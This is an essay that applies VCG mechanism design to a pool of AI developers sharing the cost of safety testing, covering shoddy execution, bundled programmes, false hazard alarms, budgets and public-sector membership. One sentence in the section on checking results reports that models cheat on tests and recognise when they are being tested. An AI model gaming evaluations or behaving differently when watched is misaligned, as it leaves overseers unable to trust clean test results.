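A member that expects to lose the testing job may not estimate its cost at all. In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) points out that even a tiny bidding cost is enough to keep such bidders away, and that the winner's price depends on the losers' bids. In the version of the example where B values the programme at 14, the operator pays A only 13 because B's cost is 13. If B never works out its cost, the operator will pay A 15.

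### A cheap test may be a bad one

The proof treats "A runs the programme" as a single outcome that is worth a fixed amount to each member. In practice, A decides how carefully to test after it has won the job. Suppose A can cut its spending from 9 to 6 by testing its own model properly and B's and C's superficially. The results are still worth 7 to A, but their value to B falls from 4 to 1 and their value to C falls from 1 to 0.

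| A's work | Cost | Value to A, B and C | Group's gain | A's payoff if it always receives 5 | A's payoff if it is paid for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 7, 4, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cut | 6 | 7, 1, 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

With a fixed payment of 5, A doubles its payoff by cutting the work, and the group loses 1. The fixed payment would reward A just as much for saving 3 through better engineering, which the group would want. A's invoices might look the same in both cases.

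If the pool instead reimbursed A's actual cost, A's payoff would be 7 however much it spent on the tests, so it would have no reason to skimp on them but also no reason to avoid waste. It could even profit by charging the pool for staff who mostly work on its own products.

The last column of the table uses an idea from *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013), which studies contractors who try their best but may fail, and who privately know their costs and chances of success. If a VCG payment depends on the chance of success that a contractor reports, every contractor will claim to be certain to succeed. Porter and colleagues instead make the payment depend on whether the contractor succeeds.

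In their example, a finished task is worth 210. One contractor has a cost of 60 and a 90% chance of success. The best alternative would bring an expected gain of 110. The first contractor wins the job, receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so its expected profit after costs is 19. Another contractor has a cost of 30 but only a 50% chance of success. If it claimed to be certain of success, it would win the job and lose 54 on average.

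For the testing pool, this means paying A what its actual results are worth to the others. A would receive 5 for thorough tests and 1 for superficial ones, so cutting the work would lower its payoff from 3 to 2. B and C would have to say in advance what superficial results would be worth to them. An honest tester can still lose money under a rule like this, because the rule guarantees a truthful contractor a profit only on average. Porter and colleagues show that when some tasks can begin only after others have succeeded, truthful reporting can no longer be made a dominant strategy. They offer a mechanism that makes it an equilibrium instead. A pool might face this problem if one member's tests needed software that another member was still building.

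Results-based payments require someone to check the results. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) describes a payment scheme for computers that share a set of jobs, where the operator can see how long each job took. The scheme pays each computer's owner for the time actually used, plus a bonus that shrinks as the time to finish everything grows. In the paper's example, one computer works for 55 units of time and the other for 60, so everything is finished after 60. If the first computer takes 100 instead, its owner is paid for the extra time, but everything finishes 40 units later and the bonus falls by 40, so the owner has no reason to delay.

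A pool operator would gain little from measuring A's time or spending, because under VCG payments A already bears its own costs. The operator needs to know how good the tests were, which is harder to measure. If a test suite finds no dangerous skills, the model may be harmless or the tests may have missed them. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognise when they are being tested, as Lawrence Chan told Axios, so a clean result is even weaker evidence that a model is harmless. Pool members may also disagree about whether A did the job properly. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and Giovannucci, 2014) addresses this problem with mechanisms that account for how much participants trust one another to complete a task.

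The operator could run spot checks. For example, it could give A a model that it knows can exploit certain flaws, without telling A, and see whether A's suite detects this. Suppose superficial work fails such a check with probability q and thorough work never does. If A loses its payment of 5 when it fails, superficial work has an average payoff of 6 − 5q, compared with 3 for thorough work. The check must then catch superficial work at least 60% of the time. With an additional fine of 10, 20% would be enough. VCG payments don't include such checks, so the pool would have to design and fund them separately.

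### Tests that share equipment and staff

The cost of one test programme often depends on which others the same developer is running. Suppose the pool is considering a second programme, on deception, that is worth 2 to A and 1 each to B and C. It would cost A 6 by itself but only 3 on top of the first programme, because A could use the same computers and engineers. B and C can't run it cheaply. An operator that judged the second programme alone would reject it, because it would cost 6 and be worth only 4 to the group. But the two programmes together are worth 16 and cost 12, so running both raises the group's gain from 3 to 4.

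To find such savings, the operator needs each member's costs for packages of programmes. Ten programmes can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 packages, and twenty can form more than a million. No developer will prepare 1,023 careful estimates when a single one may need its own study. The pool could instead ask for the cost of each programme and each shared piece of equipment, which might require thirteen estimates for ten programmes. This works if the true costs add up that way. If they don't, A cannot report them truthfully, and the least harmful approximation will depend on which packages the others' reports make more likely to be chosen.

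The operator then has to find the best plan once with everyone and once without each member, so four times for a pool of three. Taking a shortcut can make lying profitable, as it can in Kesselheim's case of matching items to bidders. Suppose the operator judges every programme by its stand-alone cost. If A is truthful, the operator rejects the deception programme and A's payoff is 3. If A reports a cost of 3 for that programme instead of 6, the operator funds both programmes. A then spends 12, gets results worth 9 to it and receives 7, for a payoff of 4. The lie corrects the operator's mistake, and A shares in the benefit. But if B and C had reported such low values for the first programme that the operator dropped it, A would have had to run the deception programme without the first and would have lost 2.

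Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, showed that this happens with almost any reasonable shortcut. They proved that a VCG rule that is truthful but not exact will sometimes choose plans arbitrarily worse than the best one, for a broad class of problems in which the operator assigns tasks at the lowest total cost. The proof assumes that costs have no upper limit. A pool that had already decided which programmes to run and only had to assign them would face such a problem.

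The operator can still safely restrict the list of plans in advance, as long as it finds the exact best plan on the shorter list. Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism, in which members report their figures and may suggest other inputs for the shortcut to try. The operator keeps whichever plan scores best on the original reports. A could then report its true cost of 6 and ask the operator to run the shortcut with 3 as well. Truthful reporting is no longer strictly a dominant strategy, but a member that thinks of a profitable lie can openly suggest it as an input instead of reporting it.

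A small pool probably wouldn't need either remedy, because an ordinary computer can check every plan. Ten programmes allow about a million plans with three developers and about 282 million with six.

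## Risk exposure when developers hold information about each other's hazards

Much of a test's value to a developer comes from the developer's risk exposure, the loss it expects to bear itself from hazards that testing could reveal. Other developers can affect this valuation in two ways. A developer may care whether a rival has to test its model or delay a release, and the rival may know something about a hazard that the developer doesn't. VCG payments can get truthful reports despite rivalry, as long as each developer knows what it stands to gain or lose from it. They fail to do so when one developer's private evidence would change another's valuation.

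### Caring whether a rival has to wait

Suppose the tests would delay A's next release by a month and cost A 4 in lost sales. The programme is then worth only 3 to A. If B picks up 3 of those sales, the programme is worth 7 to B: 4 for the results and 3 for the delay. As long as B knows these figures and nothing in A's files would change them, values are still private. The proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy holds, because it doesn't depend on why a member prefers one outcome to another.

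The operator now also counts B's profit from A's delay, so the programme is worth 3 + 7 + 1 = 11. This is more than A's cost of 9, so the tests go ahead. A receives 8, B pays 5 and C pays nothing. B's profit should count because the delay mostly moves sales from one member to another, and an operator that counted A's loss but not B's gain would reject a worthwhile programme. Counting only members' gains becomes a problem if the sales go to a developer outside the pool. The members' total would then be 8, which is less than A's cost, and the operator would cancel the tests.

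A member may also pay to stop a test. Suppose there is no delay, but A could advertise its model as tested, and C would lose 4 in business as a result. C's valuation is then 1 − 4 = −3, the total is 8, and the operator cancels the programme. C pays 2, which is what A and B together would have gained without C. Paying 2 is better for C than hiding its objection and ending up with −3, or staying out of the pool, in which case A and B would go ahead and C would lose 4 without seeing the results.

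Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, call such effects allocative externalities. They confirm that VCG payments still lead to the efficient choice if these externalities are the only complication. Simpler rules, such as a second-price auction, work less well. When firms bid for a patent in such an auction, a firm's best bid depends on which rival would win if it lost, so it has no single value to bid. In one of their examples, three firms can settle into either of two equilibria, with different winners and prices.

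VCG payments avoid this because each developer reports a value for every outcome. *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999) describes each bidder by a list of payoffs, one for each bidder that might win and one for the case where the seller keeps the object. The pool would also need a longer reporting form. If it could test any combination of three models, from none to all three, there would be eight combinations, and B might value each differently.

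Developer B may not know how much a delay to its rival A is worth to B, perhaps because only A knows how long the tests would take or how strong its next model is. B's values are then no longer private, because they depend on A's information. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) avoids this difficulty by assuming that each firm knows how much it suffers from what the others receive. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which a firm privately knows the harm it does to others, which makes honest reporting harder to secure. Developers guard their release plans closely, so a pool could easily face the harder case.

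### A false alarm that pays

Evidence about hazards creates the same problem. A developer's red team, which attacks the developer's own model to find weaknesses, may discover a flaw that other companies' models share. That finding would then change what testing is worth to those companies.

Suppose A's red team has found a way to make its model exploit unpublished software flaws. The test programme is worth 7 to A whether or not other models share this hazard. If the hazard is common among models built like A's, the programme is worth 4 to B and 1 to C, as before. If it is rare, the programme is worth 1 to B and nothing to C. Only A knows which is true. These are interdependent values, because A's information would change B's and C's valuations.

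The operator asks A for its evidence and uses it to work out what the programme is worth to B and C. (The result would be the same if A sent its evidence to B and C, and they believed it and reported their valuations themselves.) Suppose the hazard is rare. The programme is worth 8 in total and costs 9, so it should not run. If A reports that the hazard is rare, the operator cancels the programme and A gets nothing. If A reports that it is common, the operator concludes that the programme is worth 4 to B and 1 to C, runs it and pays A 5. A's payoff is 7 − 9 + 5 = 3.

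| Payoff when the hazard is rare | A calls it rare | A calls it common |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 0 | −1 |

The proof assumes that A can change the others' reported value, Oᵢ(d), only by changing the decision. It fails here because A's report about the hazard can also change that value directly, and that value determines A's payment.

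Members that pay may also want to exaggerate. In the original example, B pays 1 because the programme is worth only 8 to A and C together, 1 less than it costs. If B could produce evidence that raised A's valuation to 8, B would pay nothing. Ordinary auctions have a similar weakness. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) uses the example of two bidders for a house in the countryside to illustrate how a second-price auction stops being truthful when one bidder's value depends on what the other knows.

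A's lie works only while the others believe it. If A always calls the hazard common, B and C will learn to ignore the claim. Suppose they think that common and rare are equally likely. They then value the programme at 2.5 and 0.5 on average, so the operator runs it every time and pays A 3. The group gains 3 when the hazard is common and loses 1 when it is rare, for an average gain of 1. If the operator could trust A's evidence, it would run the programme only when the hazard was common, and the group's average gain would rise by 0.5 to 1.5.

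The pool could accept this loss and let each member report its average valuation. But ignoring A does more harm if the programme is more expensive. The average total value is only 10, so at a cost of 11 the operator would never run the programme, even when the hazard is common and the results are worth 12.

### Why a better formula will not solve it

If the operator knew that A's cost was 9, it could pay A 2 for running the programme. A's payoff would then be 7 − 9 + 2 = 0 if the programme ran and also 0 if it did not, so A would have no reason to lie about the hazard. If A's cost were 10, the right payment would be 3.

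But the operator also has to ask A for its cost. If it offers 2 when A reports a cost of 9 and 3 when A reports 10, A will report 10. If it offers the same payment whatever the cost, there is only one cost at which A is indifferent about running the programme. At a lower cost A will call the hazard common to get the job, and at a higher cost it will call it rare to avoid the job. Paying A something when the programme doesn't run won't help, because that payment must also be the same for every reported cost. The efficient choice depends on the hazard at every cost between 8 and 12, so no payment rule works throughout this range.

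Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved a much more general result. They consider members with quasilinear utility whose valuations depend on one another's information. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The information is independent, so what A knows gives no clue to what B knows.
- At least one member's information is multidimensional, so a single number can't sum it up. A meets this condition because it knows both its cost and something about the hazard.

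Outside some special cases, no mechanism can then both make the efficient choice and make truth-telling a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, where truth is each member's best report on average as long as the others are truthful. This requirement is much weaker than making truth-telling a dominant strategy. Money from outside wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the operator can run any deficit.

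One part of the proof covers information that affects other members and the efficient choice but not its owner, like A's evidence in the example. Another part covers information that also affects its owner. Suppose the pool can fund either hacking tests or deception tests, and A has evidence about both hazards. One more unit of bad news about either hazard makes the tests for that hazard worth 1 more to A. It also makes them worth more to the others, by 1 for hacking and by 3 for deception.

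For A, one unit of news about hacking exactly offsets one unit about deception. A truthful mechanism has to use this one-to-one rate, because it can't distinguish between two versions of A that have the same preferences between the tests. For the whole group, a unit of news about hacking has an effect of 2 and a unit about deception has an effect of 4, so an efficient choice requires a different rate, with two units about hacking offsetting one about deception. The two rates match if values are private or if each piece of news affects every member equally, but otherwise only by coincidence. Even a small effect on others can make exact efficiency impossible, though the resulting loss may also be small.

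Jehiel and Moldovanu do construct an efficient mechanism for cases where each member's information is a single number, provided that news which shifts a member towards one outcome also shifts the group's total value towards it. Developers are unlikely to fit this exception, since each has a cost, a valuation and its own evidence about hazards.

In an ex post equilibrium, telling the truth is each member's best reply if the others are truthful, whatever their information turns out to be. In their later survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu report that a pool usually cannot achieve this when at least two members have multidimensional information, even if it gives up on efficiency. Outside special cases, the only rules that achieve it ignore the members' information altogether.

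Dominant strategies are harder still to achieve, because truthful reporting would have to be best even when the others lie. *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) shows this with a single-item auction. Each of two bidders has a private number between 0 and 1, and its value for the item is its own number plus β times the other's. The possible numbers are evenly spaced, 1/K apart. If β is greater than 1/K, truth can be a dominant strategy only if a bidder's chance of winning doesn't depend on its own report. A β of 0.2 has this effect when the numbers are 0.1 apart, and any β above zero does when they vary continuously. Developers' valuations can vary almost continuously, so a pool with shared hazards will probably have to settle for truthful reporting in some kind of equilibrium.

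The pool could also settle for a less efficient choice. In *Interdependent Public Projects*, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022) studied groups that choose among shared projects when each member has one piece of private information. They found cases where no universally truthful mechanism (one that stays truthful however its random draws come out) can guarantee a better result than picking a project at random. This is true even when a member's own information matters less as the others' information gets stronger, a condition that allows good guarantees in auctions.

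If the group can exclude some members from a project, it can guarantee a quarter of the best total value, under some conditions on how the members' information combines. The mechanism excludes a random group of members, who then have no stake in the outcome and no reason to lie. The testing pool could exclude developers by withholding results from them, but one of those developers might have a dangerous model. The guarantee also ignores project costs. If the best total value is 12 and the cost is 9, the guaranteed value of 3 is less than the cost. Guarantees on the gain after costs are a newer subject. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) notes that a 2025 paper still listed them as an open direction for trade with interdependent values.

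### Paying A what the others actually gain

These impossibility results assume that payments depend only on what members report before the operator decides. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found an efficient mechanism for cases where members can observe their own payoffs before the final transfers. It is a Groves mechanism in two stages:

1. Members report their information, and the operator carries out the outcome that looks best.
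2. Members observe what the outcome was worth to them and report this figure. The operator then bases the Groves payments on these second reports.

Suppose A again reports a rare hazard as common. The programme runs, and B and C discover that the results are worth 1 and 0 to them. A therefore receives 1 instead of 5, and its payoff is 7 − 9 + 1 = −1, compared with 0 if it had told the truth. If the hazard really is common, an honest A still ends up with 3. A's payoff now rises and falls with the group's actual gain, so A wants the operator to have the best possible information.

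Developers would struggle to carry out the second stage because they can't observe the payoff from an averted disaster. B's valuation of 4 might represent a 4% chance of avoiding a loss of 100. If the tests reveal a flaw and B fixes it, B sees a year without a disaster, but it would probably have seen the same thing if the hazard had been rare and the tests nearly useless. B can therefore report only a revised guess of the tests' value.

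The operator could instead charge A for the accidents that B and C suffer when the pool doesn't run the tests, which are easier to observe. Suppose an accident costs a developer 100 and the tests would prevent it. Skipping the tests costs B and C together an average of 1 if the hazard is rare and 5 if it is common. A also expects to lose 7 of its own, so skipping the tests would cost A either 8 or 12, compared with 9 for running them. A would then want to run them only when the hazard was common, as the pool wants. But the operator would bill A 100 after an accident, perhaps years later, when A might not have the money to pay.

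The second stage has another weakness. B's report of its own payoff affects what A receives but not what B pays, so B is indifferent between telling the truth and lying. B could cost A 4 by reporting that the results were worthless. Quasilinear utility assumes that B doesn't care how much money A has, but a competitor might well care, and even a slight wish to see A poorer would be enough to make B lie. Jehiel and Moldovanu cite models in which bidders benefit from having financially weaker rivals.

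### Agreeing on the hazard before reporting valuations

McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, put the extra stage before the decision. Members first report their evidence about the hazard. The operator combines these reports into an estimate, such as a 90% chance that the hazard is common, and shares it with all members. Each member then reports its valuations given that estimate, and the operator applies ordinary VCG payments. If the first stage reveals all the relevant evidence, no member can learn anything more from another's files, so values become private.

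This also reduces how much members have to reveal. With four possible outcomes and five levels of hazard, a single-stage mechanism might need twenty valuations from each member, whereas with a posted estimate each member reports its evidence and only four valuations. In a small pool, the posted estimate can still reveal what other members reported. If A reports "common" and the operator posts a low probability, A can infer that both B and C reported "rare".

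Members also need a reason to be honest in the first stage. McLean and Postlewaite give an example in which three bidders each receive a clue about which of two situations they are in. A bidder earns a reward if its report is in the majority. Because the clues are usually right, each bidder expects the others to have received the same clue, so an honest report is more likely to match theirs.

The pool could use this rule if each developer had its own evidence about the hazard. Suppose the hazard is equally likely at the outset to be common or rare, and each developer's evidence is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The operator should run the programme if at least two of the three developers have evidence that the hazard is common.

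Suppose A's evidence points to "rare". There is an 18% chance that B's and C's evidence conflicts, in which case A's report decides whether the operator posts 10% or 90%. By reporting "common", A gains about 0.50 on average, before any reward. An honest report puts A in the majority 91% of the time, and a lie only 27% of the time. The reward must therefore be at least 0.50/0.64, or about 0.79. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

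| How often each developer's evidence is right | Smallest reward that keeps A honest |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 5.9 |
| 55% | 39 |

These rewards are transfers, so they don't use up resources as testing does, but they add to the operator's deficit. When the evidence is weak, they can exceed the value of the whole programme.

McLean and Postlewaite prove that small rewards are enough if each member is informationally small compared with how much its beliefs about the others' evidence depend on its own evidence. A member is informationally small if it expects its report to have little effect on the posted estimate, given what the others report. At 99% accuracy, B's and C's evidence almost always settles the question without A's. A large group with plenty of overlapping evidence could also meet the condition.

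The method works only if the members' evidence is correlated, which is how it avoids the 1998 impossibility theorem. A pool of a few developers probably would not meet that condition, especially for a new hazard. The company that finds a flaw first may have nearly all the evidence, and that is when the pool most needs its report. In the false-alarm example, B and C have no evidence of their own, so the operator has nothing to compare with A's report. As the correlation disappears, the necessary rewards grow without limit. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that any cap on payments restores the impossibility when the evidence is close to independent.

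Rewards for agreement also leave room for a convenient shared story. If all three developers always called the hazard common, each would be in the majority every time. (The Bayesian Truth Serum, another way to reward reports that nobody can check, uses a different comparison.)

Daddario and colleagues extended the two-stage approach to companies that are also rivals. In their main example, telecommunications firms compete for parts of the radio spectrum. Each firm knows how much interference it would suffer from the others' use, but all of them are unsure about future regulation, and each has some private evidence about it. AI developers that compete with one another and face shared hazards are in a similar position. But the model fits a testing pool poorly in two ways. A firm that receives no spectrum can't suffer from what the others receive, whereas a developer outside the pool can still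 lose business to its members. Also, any deficit the rewards create disappears only as the number of firms grows very large.

### Paying according to outside data

The operator could check A's claim against evidence that doesn't come from the members. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024), members report their preferences and evidence, and the operator uses these reports to choose an outcome. The operator then obtains an outside estimate of the facts before settling the final payments. The payments follow the VCG formula, but the operator calculates the others' valuations from the outside estimate instead of the members' evidence.

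In the pool, B would report that the programme is worth 4 to it if the hazard is common and 1 if it is rare, and C would report 1 and 0. If A calls a rare hazard common, the programme runs, but the outside data later show that the hazard is rare. A receives 1 and ends up with −1, as it would under Mezzetti's mechanism, but B and C don't have to observe or report how much they benefited. The operator could pay A 5 on delivery and reclaim 4 when the data arrive, as long as A still had the money.

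A also has a reason to collect evidence. If common and rare are equally likely, an honest A earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If the pool ignored A's evidence, A would earn 1. The extra 0.5 equals the evidence's value to the group.

The outside estimate doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the programme is worth 1 + 3s to B and s to C, where s is the share of models with the flaw. An evaluator tests a random sample of models and reports the share it finds. If the true share is 10%, A's payment will average 1.4, though it may vary from sample to sample. Since A can't predict the error, an unbiased estimate gives it the same incentives as the true figure. This works exactly only if valuations are linear in s. If B's valuation jumped once the share passed some threshold, the sampling errors might not cancel out. Bergemann and colleagues show that A's possible gain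 from lying still shrinks towards zero as the data improve, if valuations and beliefs change smoothly enough.

Online advertising suits this method because a platform can count thousands of clicks. The pool's most obvious source of data is the test programme, but A runs it and could report flaws that would raise its own payment, so an independent evaluator would have to check some of the models. There are few frontier models to sample, and their developers control access to them. Even if the evaluator's fee didn't depend on its findings, A could gain or lose millions of dollars because of them and would have a reason to put pressure on the evaluator.

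Data may also be missing for tests the pool doesn't fund. Bergemann and colleagues describe this problem for adverts with different click rates. The winning advertiser should pay according to what the slot was worth to its closest rival, but the platform can't observe clicks on an advert it didn't show. Similarly, if A's presence makes the pool choose hacking tests over deception tests, A's payment depends partly on what the deception tests would have been worth. The pool would need to get that estimate from another source.

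Outside data about a hazard also won't settle uncertainty about rivalry. The method fails if one member's valuation depends directly on another's private preferences. For example, if B's gain from delaying A depends on A's secret release plans, an accurate measure of the software hazard won't reveal that gain.

The method seems most useful for hazards that an evaluator can measure in several companies' models within a few months, such as the ability to exploit a particular kind of software flaw. It is much less useful for rare catastrophes, which may provide no data until they happen. For those hazards, a small pool might do better to use average valuations, even though it will sometimes fund the wrong tests.

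All three methods make truth-telling an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy, so they depend on developers trusting one another to be honest. Suppose the operator uses outside data, each developer's evidence is right 90% of the time, and A's evidence indicates that the hazard is rare. A knows that B and C always call the hazard common, whatever their evidence shows. The operator sees two reports against one, estimates a 90% chance that the hazard is common and plans to run the programme. A knows that the real chance is 10%. It expects an average payment of only 1.4 for running the tests, which would leave it with −0.6. A would do better to report a cost of 12 instead of 9, so that the operator cancels the programme.

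## Limited liability, budgets and harm to the public

A developer may know exactly what a test is worth to it and still be unable to pay that much. The proof that VCG payments make truthful reporting optimal rules this out by assuming that a dollar always counts the same (quasilinear utility). A developer's valuation can also leave out most of the harm its model could do to other people. Under VCG payments, the developer will then truthfully report a value far below what the test is worth to society.

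### Members that cannot pay what a test is worth

Rothkopf once advised a bidder that valued a radio spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million, so it stopped bidding at that price. The seller could not have told from the bids that the bidder valued the licence at more than $65 million. A rival that valued it at $70 million could have won despite valuing it less than Rothkopf's client did.

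A spending limit like this makes the outcome less efficient, but it doesn't always make reporting harder. In a second-price auction, Rothkopf's client could bid $65 million, which would win the licence at any price it could afford. Reporting is also simple in the pool if the only decision is whether to run one programme. Suppose B values the programme at 4 but can spend only 0.5 (in millions of dollars, as before). If B reports 0.5, the total value is 8.5, less than A's cost of 9, so the operator cancels the programme and the group misses out on a gain of 3. But B can't do better with a different report, because any report that gets the programme funded would require B to pay 1, more than it can spend. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) show in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* that a version of VCG in which members report the most they would pay stays truthful under mild conditions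 when there are only two outcomes.

With three outcomes, B can run into trouble. Suppose A could also run an extended programme at a cost of 12. B values the basic programme at 4 and the extended one at 7, but can't spend more than 2. C values either at 1. B's bill depends on what A reports:

| A's values (basic, extended) | B's bill for basic | B's bill for extended | What B wants | Extra value B must report for the extension |
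|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Basic | Less than 1.5 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 | 2 | Extended | More than 2 |

The extension is worth 3 more to B. If B reports this in the first case, the operator chooses the extended programme and sends B a bill it can't pay. If B understates the extension's value to avoid this, it misses a programme it could have afforded in the second case. No report is best in both cases, so B has to guess A's values.

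Ma and colleagues show that B violates a condition: the extra amount a member would pay for one outcome over another must not depend on how much it is already paying. B would pay 2 more for the extension if the basic programme were free, but only 1 more if it already had to pay 1. With at least three outcomes, adding a single preference like B's to the quasilinear ones rules out every reasonable mechanism except a dictatorship, in which one member chooses from a list of fixed prices. A "reasonable" mechanism must, among other things, never pay members, so this theorem doesn't directly cover a pool that pays A. But Ma and colleagues prove a similar result without that requirement for a somewhat wider range of preferences.

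Auction theorists have found the same problem. According to *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014), Ausubel and Milgrom showed in 2002 that bidders with limited budgets have no dominant strategy in a VCG auction. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020) gives a case where even the best equilibrium of a VCG auction achieves only about half the possible value, counting each bidder's value only up to its budget.

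The known fixes are only partial. For auctions of identical items, *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) presents a truthful mechanism that leaves no mutually beneficial trades undone, but it chooses partly at random, as any such mechanism must when budgets are private. *A near Pareto optimal auction with budget constraints* (2025) proposes charging winners the value of the highest losing bidder, capped at that bidder's budget. Bidders then never gain by understating their value or budget, but they might gain by overstating one. Neither paper covers tests whose results everyone shares.

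Budgets would probably matter most for small developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that in mid-2025 the startup Imbue had annualized revenue of less than $10 million and Mistral about $30 million. A $2 million bill would be a serious expense for either, but trivial for Google. A testing team inside a large company may still have a fixed annual budget, and then its reports could have the same problem. The pool could ease this by letting members pay in instalments.

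### A truthful report of the wrong number

Risk aversion does less damage to VCG than a spending limit does. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of losing $8 billion, and testing would remove this risk. The average loss is $80 million, but a risk-averse owner would pay more than that to avoid it. If losing a given percentage of wealth hurts the owner equally at every level of wealth, the owner would pay about $160 million. The developer can report that figure. Paying it would take less than 2% of the developer's wealth, so a dollar would be worth nearly the same to the owner before and after the payment, and quasilinear utility would be a good approximation. The approximation would be poor if the payments themselves were large gambles, such as a bill for other members' accidents.

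Possible bankruptcy usually has the opposite effect, lowering the value a developer places on testing. Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing $50 billion, and testing would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. The tests are then worth $500 million to society. But if the developer can lose at most $2 billion before it goes bankrupt, they are worth only $20 million to the developer. Its owners lose the same $2 billion whether the disaster costs $5 billion or $50 billion. VCG payments would get the developer to report $20 million, because that is what the tests are truly worth to it.

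If the developer also has a 30% chance of going bankrupt for some other reason before the disaster could happen, the figure falls to $14 million. Limited assets can also encourage spending on precautions. Trout cites the economist T. Randolph Beard's point that if a disaster bankrupts a company, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so precautions cost its owners less. But with a 2% chance of disaster, a dollar spent on testing would still cost the owners about 98 cents, so this effect does little to offset the gap for rare disasters.

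Now suppose A is the developer with $2 billion to lose. A could run the tests for 100 (again in millions of dollars), and B could run them for 130. The results are worth 20 to A and 10 each to B and C. The members' total of 40 is less than the lowest cost, 100, so the operator cancels the programme. The tests would have been worth 500 to society by lowering the risk of disaster, plus another 20 to B and C, so after the cost of 100 society would have gained 420. Cancelling is still efficient for the pool, because its total leaves out everyone who isn't a member.

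### How much the largest developers can lose

Some developers could pay far more than $2 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to compensate its victims fully. Trout asked which AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions, so Trout thought it "extremely unlikely" that any of them would be judgment-proof. Many startups plausibly would be. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their investors might either provide more money after an accident or rush to pull out. These figures date from mid-2025, and the finances of AI startups change quickly.

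Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the industry's most important distortion, because Trout's earlier work, like that of the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, had treated it as the main one. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Competition for market share, overconfidence and the chance to benefit from rivals' safety research may matter more. A testing pool would help with the problem of benefiting from rivals' research, because the operator counts what the results are worth to every member. It wouldn't help with overconfidence, since an overconfident developer would truthfully report too low a value.

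The finding is reassuring only for losses of around $20 billion. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) warns that a large enough catastrophe would still bankrupt AI companies and leave victims or taxpayers to pay. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, which the largest companies could cover. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Cutting the chance of a disaster that size by one percentage point would be worth $160 billion to society, but only $5 billion to a company with $500 billion to lose. That is about 3% of the social value, compared with 4% in the earlier example.

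Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers covered the whole loss and charged less to companies that tested their models. But the policies on sale are far too small. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists AI liability cover of $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. The larger policy would cover a thousandth of the losses from a $50 billion disaster. Trout says OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover, and proposes that AI companies form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. The mutual would have a reason to pay for tests that protect people its members might harm, but only to the extent that its policies covered the losses.

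### A public body as a member of the pool

A government agency could join the pool and report what the tests are worth to everybody outside it. In the example, it should report 480 and not 500, because A's report already includes the 20 that A expects to save in compensation. The programme then goes ahead with these payments:

| Member | Valuation of the outcome | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
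| A | 20 − 100 = −80 | receives 130 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Public body | 480 | pays 60 | 420 |

The agency pays 60 because that is what the other three would lose from the programme before payments. Any report above 60 gives the same result, so the agency only needs to be confident that testing cuts the chance of the disaster by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

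But the agency has to be able to pay. If the US government's testing center reported its whole annual budget of 10, the total value would be 50 and the operator would cancel the programme. Raising the budget would also leave taxpayers paying A to check a hazard that A created, which many people would find unfair. (The operator would still be 70 short, because it pays A 130 and collects only 60.)

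The officials' own incentives are another difficulty. The agency does best by reporting truthfully if it cares about the public's benefit minus the public money spent. But officials who mainly fear blame for a disaster might overstate the benefit, and those who want good relations with the industry might understate it. VCG payments wouldn't correct either tendency, because the officials aren't spending their own money.

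The agency would also rely partly on the developers' evidence, so A could again profit from a false alarm, receiving 130 for work that costs it 100. If nobody else could run the tests, A would receive 500, and every extra dollar in the agency's valuation would raise A's payment by a dollar.

The operator could add 480 to the total for any outcome in which the tests run, instead of making the public a paying member. No developer's report can change that number, so reporting truthfully remains a dominant strategy. Ma and colleagues note that VCG works for a family of such adjusted totals, including ones that give some members' values more weight than others'. But the agency would no longer pay 60, and the pool would be short by the full 130.

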